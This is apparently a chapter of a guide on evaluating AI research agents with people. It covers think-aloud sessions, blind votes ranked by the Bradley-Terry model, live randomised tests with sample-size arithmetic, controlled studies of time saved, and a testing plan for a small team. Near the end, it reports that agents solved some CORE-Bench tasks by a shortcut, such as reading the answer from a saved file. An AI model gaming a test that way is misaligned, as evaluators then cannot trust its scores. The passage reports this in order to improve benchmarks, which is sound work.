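In an observed session, a participant brings a real question, uses the agent as usual and thinks aloud while someone takes notes. In *InterDeepResearch*, Pan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran such sessions with eight frequent users of research agents before designing their own agent. Each participant gave a question to their preferred agent and said when they would have liked to step in while it worked. After reading the report, they described what had stopped them from stepping in.

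The participants had trouble seeing what the agent was doing, correcting it before it finished, and tracing a conclusion back to its evidence. One participant often noticed the agent going off course but could "only watch helplessly". A benchmark that scores only the finished report wouldn't measure these problems.

Eight people are enough to find common problems. If a problem affects 30% of users, there is a 94% chance that at least one of eight will run into it, but for a problem that affects 5%, the chance is only 34%. However, eight is far too few to measure how common a problem is. If three of them run into it, the true share could be anywhere from 9% to 76%.

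Sessions can also explain a mixed rating. Pan and colleagues later had 15 people try the finished system, which shows the agent's work in three linked views. Eight gave the links between the views the top rating, but six gave them three out of five or less. In the sessions, some people kept switching between views, while others worked almost entirely in one and had little use for the links.

The average ratings from the same study are harder to interpret. Participants gave the system 4.8 out of 5 for showing how the agent worked, but they could compare it with other agents only from memory. The researchers had also just taught them to use it. Both studies also included only frequent users, so they left out people who had given up on research agents.

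People may also behave differently when watched, for example by checking more sources. Observed sessions are therefore best for finding problems and the reasons behind them, as in the MyScholarQA study, where users raised complaints that LLM judges couldn't predict.

### Blind votes and the Bradley-Terry model

A team can find out which of two agents people prefer by having users ask their own questions and vote for the better of the two answers. Votes tend to be more consistent than scores. According to *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report*, the company StepFun first asked people to score reports from 0 to 10, but different people gave very different scores. A scale from 0 to 3 was too coarse to separate the reports.

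With three or more agents, simple win rates can mislead because some agents may face weaker opponents. The Bradley-Terry model allows for this. It is the Search Arena formula without the term for length or citations, so the log-odds that A beats B are simply the difference between the two agents' strengths. Software finds the strengths that make the actual votes most likely. Zhao and colleagues count a tie in SciArena as half a win for each side, and refit the model to 100 random resamples of the votes to see how much the strengths vary. Most platforms convert the strengths to a scale on which:

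chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) ÷ 400))

*Deep Research Comparator* (2025), from Carnegie Mellon University and Amazon, applied the model to three research agents. Seventeen students and industry researchers voted on reports for 176 queries. They could also upvote or downvote individual research steps and highlighted passages. An LLM judge separately scored the agents' clarity and insight on the DeepResearchGym benchmark.

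| Agent | Bradley-Terry score | Clarity | Insight | Upvotes on steps | Upvotes on passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Researcher | 1135 | 89.8 | 90.4 | 74.7% | 88.5% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 1087 | 89.5 | 89.3 | 90.7% | 90.4% |
| Simple DeepResearch | 1000 | 89.4 | 79.4 | 90.3% | 78.9% |

GPT Researcher leads Perplexity by 48 points, which gives it a 57% chance of winning a vote:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−48 ÷ 400)) = 0.57

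So few votes can't establish which of the two is better. If the 176 queries were spread evenly over the three pairs of agents, about 59 votes compared these two directly. Their results against the third agent add about half as much information, bringing the total to the equivalent of roughly 88 direct votes. The 95% range for GPT Researcher's chance of winning is then about 47% to 67%, which includes an even split. The real range is probably wider because each person contributed about ten queries. A team would need about 400 direct votes to have an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 57%.

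Larger differences take far fewer votes to detect. In *DSArena*, the top model won 324 of its 366 comparisons, and a couple of dozen votes would have been enough to show that it beat its typical opponent.

The votes and both benchmark measures put the three agents in the same order. This is some evidence of agreement, but a random order of three agents would match one time in six, and the clarity scores are almost identical. The most convincing shared result is that Simple DeepResearch, the makers' own baseline, came last, with an insight score about ten points below the others.

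The annotators agreed little. Several of them judged the same four questions, which gave 12 comparisons, and four of these ended in an even split. The average majority was 70%. Judging by the percentages, each comparison had roughly three to six voters, and groups that small would produce majorities of about 70% even if they voted at random. Only one pair of systems gave a consistent result, with most voters preferring GPT Researcher to Perplexity on all four questions.

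*Deep Research Comparator* attributes the low agreement to the small number of queries and the similar quality of the agents. The questions may also have contributed, because they covered subjects such as Spanish golf properties and remote car starters, which the annotators probably had no reason to care about. Agreement was higher (82%) in SciArena, where voters judged questions close to their own fields.

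Having several people judge each pair makes each label more reliable. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) used at least three experts per pair and kept the majority's choice as training data. A team that only wants to rank two agents usually learns more by collecting the extra votes on new questions.

GPT Researcher had the highest-ranked reports but the worst-rated steps. It runs several sub-agents in parallel, and the messages users see are short and loosely ordered. Simple DeepResearch shows its reasoning and actions in detail. The step ratings therefore probably reflect how each agent displays its work more than how well it does the research.

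The headings for steps and text passages appear to be swapped in the paper's table of counts. The table lists 445 up and 151 down for GPT Researcher's text passages, but 445 ÷ 596 is 74.66%, the rate the paper reports for steps. The other two agents' counts also fit a swap, and the table above corrects for it. Without the correction, GPT Researcher would seem to have the worst-rated passages, when Simple DeepResearch actually does.

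### Randomised comparisons in live use

Votes don't show whether people will come back. To measure that, a team can randomly give some users the new version and others the old one during the same weeks, then compare return visits, errors or clicks. The main difficulty is getting enough data. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, a common rule for the number needed in each group is:

n = 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

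Here p is the average rate across the two groups and d is the difference to detect. The 16 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. For a rise in click-through rate from 4.0% to 4.5%:

n = 16 × 0.0425 × 0.9575 ÷ 0.005² ≈ 26,000 reports in each group

At the rate Scholar QA received questions after its launch, collecting the 52,000 reports would take more than 15 weeks. Other outcomes need different amounts of data:

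| Outcome | Old version | New version | Needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click-through rate | 4% | 5% | 6,900 reports |
| New users who return | 53% | 56% | 4,400 new users |
| Thumbs up, as a share of ratings | 85% | 88% | 2,100 ratings |

The last row looks cheapest, but if users rate only 2% of reports, 2,100 ratings require more than 100,000 reports.

Real improvements may be smaller than any of these. *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025) compared a new AI search system with the existing one on 1% of traffic on Baidu, the Chinese search engine. In relative terms, daily users rose by 1.85% and time on the page by 0.52%, while users changed their queries 1.45% less often. A 2% relative rise would move a click-through rate of 4% only to 4.08%, and detecting that would require nearly a million reports in each group.

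Teams should randomly assign a version of the agent to each user rather than to each query. If each query gets a random version, the same person sees both, and a bad report from one may lower their opinion of the other. If they then stop using the agent, the team can't tell which version made them leave. Users may also notice the agent behaving differently from one question to the next.

Randomising users requires more data than randomising reports, because one person's reports tend to have similar outcomes. Suppose users average four reports each, and the outcomes of any two reports from the same person have a correlation of 0.2. The number of reports needed then rises from 26,000 to 26,000 × (1 + 3 × 0.2), or about 42,000. A team that randomises users but analyses their reports as if they were independent will be too confident in its result.

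Before the test, the team can run an A/A test, in which both groups get the same version. A clear difference between the groups would suggest a fault in how the software assigns users or records what they do. *Selling in the Wild* (2026), which tested a shopping agent by randomising visitors on 100 websites, ran this check beforehand, and 98 sites passed. The earlier data also helped reduce noise in the main comparison.

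A large, well-run test can still mislead if it measures the wrong thing. In *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), trained judges at Microsoft reviewed recordings of search sessions. They judged that the person had found what they needed in 53.2% of the queries without a click, and that 6.5% of the queries with a click had failed. The sample deliberately included many difficult sessions, so these aren't the rates for all searches.

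Hwang and colleagues then trained a model to predict success from clicks, scrolling, time on the page and rewritten queries. They averaged its predictions over a session to get a session success rate. In one live test, a new ranking model increased clicks but reduced the predicted number of people who found their answer without clicking. The overall success rate didn't clearly change, so the team investigated further instead of releasing the new model.

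Across about 4,000 experiments, this measure changed significantly about 2.5 times as often as the number of sessions per user. It is therefore more sensitive, but not necessarily right. In 12 tests where sessions per user had clearly changed, the new measure agreed on the direction in seven, was inconclusive in four and disagreed in one.

### A live test set against benchmarks

The closest published example for research agents comes from OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned an underlying model to each conversation and asked users for a rating out of five after each piece of work. About 15,000 people took part and rated roughly 5% of interactions. Randomising conversations rather than users works for ratings of a single conversation, but not for measuring whether users return.

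In one test, users rated GPT-5 about 8% lower than Claude Sonnet 4, although GPT-5 scored higher on six of seven benchmarks. Chen and colleagues compared the differences in user ratings with the differences in benchmark scores for seven types of task. They report a weak negative correlation, but the differences they list give a correlation of about +0.3. With only seven pairs, neither correlation is clearly different from zero.

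On deep research, one of the seven types, GPT-5 led by 14.6% on the matching benchmark, but users rated it 7.8% lower. The lower rating could easily be due to chance, because some of the comparisons by task use as few as 35 ratings. In a comparison of two Claude models with 150 ratings each, the margin of error was about eight percentage points. With 35 ratings each, it would be about 16.

To get more out of sparse ratings, Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict them from features such as the user's tone and whether the user's code was saved to a shared project. They adjusted each average as follows:

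estimate = average rating + λ × (average prediction for unrated sessions − average prediction for rated sessions)

The weight λ depends on how well the predictions match real ratings. Chen and colleagues report that the method narrowed their margins of error by about 40% on average. That is surprisingly large, because the predictions had a correlation of only 0.29 with real ratings, which should narrow the margins by about 4%. This may be because the model had learned from some of the same ratings, which would make the reported margins too narrow. The method also assumes that rated and unrated sessions are alike, so it can't correct for differences between users who rate and users who don't. Here, the users who rated had sent noticeably more messages than those who didn't.

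### Whether people do the work better

Users can like a report, click on its sources and come back the next week even if the agent hasn't improved their work. To test whether the agent helps, researchers randomly assign people or tasks to one of two conditions, with the agent or without it, then compare the time taken and the quality of the work. Many call the result "uplift", but *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids using this as its main term because the word implies an improvement that the evidence may not support.

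*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a study like this for CORE-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether agents can reproduce a paper's results from its code and data. The best agents scored between 97% and 100% on the corrected version, so the score could no longer distinguish between them. It also didn't measure how much they helped a person doing the same job.

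Five people with master's degrees in data science each tried to reproduce results from ten papers, using a coding agent running GPT-5.4 for five of the papers and no generative AI for the other five. Each person's papers were randomly assigned. The study covered 20 papers in 50 sessions, each limited to three hours.

Sessions without the agent took 2.11 times as long as sessions with it. The true ratio may be higher, because five of the 25 sessions without the agent ran into the time limit and none of the sessions with it did. In 19 of the 25 sessions with the agent, it did all the work after the person had started it. Both the benchmark and the human study therefore show that the agent is useful for this work.

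However, the five participants had also co-written the study and knew when they were using the agent. More importantly, Nadgir and colleagues didn't check whether the reproductions were correct. For a research agent, this would be a serious gap, since someone who accepts a wrong report also finishes quickly. Nadgir and colleagues also point out that people who reproduce a paper by hand may learn more about it and its code.

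Comparing completion times only among people who answer correctly can make a helpful agent look slow. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025) tested an agent for managing access to company computer systems. It compared times this way for two of its tasks, so that anyone who gave up early without the agent would not seem fast. But suppose four out of ten people succeed without an agent, in 20 minutes on average. With it, the same four take 15 minutes, and four others who would have failed succeed in 30. The average time among successful people rises to 22.5 minutes, although nobody has done worse. Counting correct answers within a fixed time avoids this problem.

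Access to an agent doesn't always improve the report a person writes. In *Collaborative Search Meets Large Language Models* (2026), people wrote 320 reports with either Google Search or one of three AI agents, and an LLM judge scored them. Reports written with Google Search scored 4.56 for richness, and those written with the best agent scored 4.48. This is partly because some agents' answers were limited in length, so the result might not apply to agents that write long reports.

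A team could test a research agent by asking public health workers to write two mosquito-monitoring plans, one with the agent and one without, in random order. Specialists would mark the plans without knowing which ones were written with the agent. By the same sample-size rule, detecting a rise in acceptable plans from 50% to 70% takes about 96 plans in each group, while detecting a rise from 70% to 75% takes nearly 1,300. This kind of study is therefore much more useful for finding out whether an agent helps at all than for choosing between two good versions, as in the experiment with clinicians and two search engines.

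### Votes for some questions, rubrics for others

StepFun used two evaluation methods in ADR-Bench, its Chinese-language benchmark for research agents. For the 70 general questions, trained evaluators compared anonymous reports side by side, because StepFun thought no rubric could list everything a good answer to an open question might contain. The evaluators chose the better report or called both good, fair or poor, and explained why. They checked only the most important facts, because checking every fact would have taken too long.

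Experts wrote rubrics for the 40 questions on law and finance, and a language model used them to score the reports. Any report with an error that the experts considered fatal scored zero.

StepFun's own agent won more of the general comparisons than it lost against every other system. Against Google's Gemini Deep Research, it won or tied 47 of 70, and the paper treats this 67% as evidence that the agent is at least as good. But Gemini's rate could be almost as high, because ties count for both systems. The agent lost 23 comparisons and won at least 24, so at most 23 were ties, and Gemini may have won or tied as many as 46.

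On law and finance, Gemini was alone in the top group, with a score between 25 and 35. StepFun's and OpenAI's agents were in the next group, between 15 and 25. These results don't contradict the votes, because the questions and graders were both different, but that also means they can't show whether Gemini's lead came from the subjects or the scoring method. StepFun could have separated these explanations by also having people compare reports on some of the law and finance questions.

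Using readers and a rubric together was most useful during development. An earlier version of the agent had a good score of 57 on another benchmark, ResearchRubrics, but readers found that its reports listed facts without connecting them. StepFun might not have noticed this without the readers, because the rubric gave credit for the presence of each point. When StepFun asked for fewer lists and more depth, the agent often stopped early and left points out, which StepFun might have missed without the rubric. StepFun then changed the training data to favour connected paragraphs, and kept a new training report only if it was deeper without covering less. The final version scored 61.4.

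With ten questions, testing one agent against five rivals takes 50 comparisons, while comparing every pair to rank all six takes 150. A team that only wants to know how its own agent compares with the rivals can skip the other 100.

### A plan for a small team

Suppose a small team has a new version with a higher benchmark score and receives about 1,000 queries a week. It could work in this order:

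1. **Decide what would stop the release.** The team writes this down before seeing any results. It might be a clear preference for the old version, or more unsupported citations.
2. **Read complaints and watch eight people.** The participants bring their own questions, and at least two should be people who stopped using the agent. The team fixes obvious faults before measuring anything.
3. **Collect 200 to 400 blind votes between the two versions.** About 200 are enough to detect a 60% preference, and 400 a 57% preference. A second person with similar knowledge judges 50 of the same pairs, to show how far users agree.
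4. **Have a specialist check the facts and citations in 30 pairs of reports.** The specialist shouldn't see the votes, which may have gone to the less accurate report.
5. **Run the new version live for half of the users.** Four weeks would give about 2,000 reports per group. That is too few to detect a change in click-through rate smaller than about two percentage points, but enough to notice if errors double from 2% to 4%.
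6. **Measure work outcomes only if a decision depends on them.** A customer deciding whether to buy the agent may need this evidence, but the team rarely needs it to choose between two similar versions.

Finally, the team turns confirmed complaints into new test items. For the Scholar QA complaint about a source on rabbits instead of rats, a new item could keep the user's question, with private details removed, and require every study cited as evidence about rats to have used rats. The team should run the old version of the agent on the new item several times. If it always passes, the failure may be rare, and the item needs many runs to detect it.

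The team should also add questions from satisfied users, because a set built only from requests for more detail would reward longer reports even for people who liked the short ones. The team should keep some of the new items from the developers so that they can't tune the agent to them. It should also report results on the complaint items separately from the original benchmark, because complaints over-represent failures and mixing them in would lower the score even if the agent hadn't changed.

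New items can contain mistakes too. When Nadgir and colleagues read the agents' logs on the 45 tasks of the hardest CORE-Bench set, they found 15 errors in the tasks and 20 tasks that agents could solve by a shortcut, such as reading the answer from a saved file. Most of these problems would have been hard to find with weaker agents, which rarely got far enough to reveal them. The team should read the agent's logs on every new item, including those the agent passes, and read the new logs after changing the underlying model.
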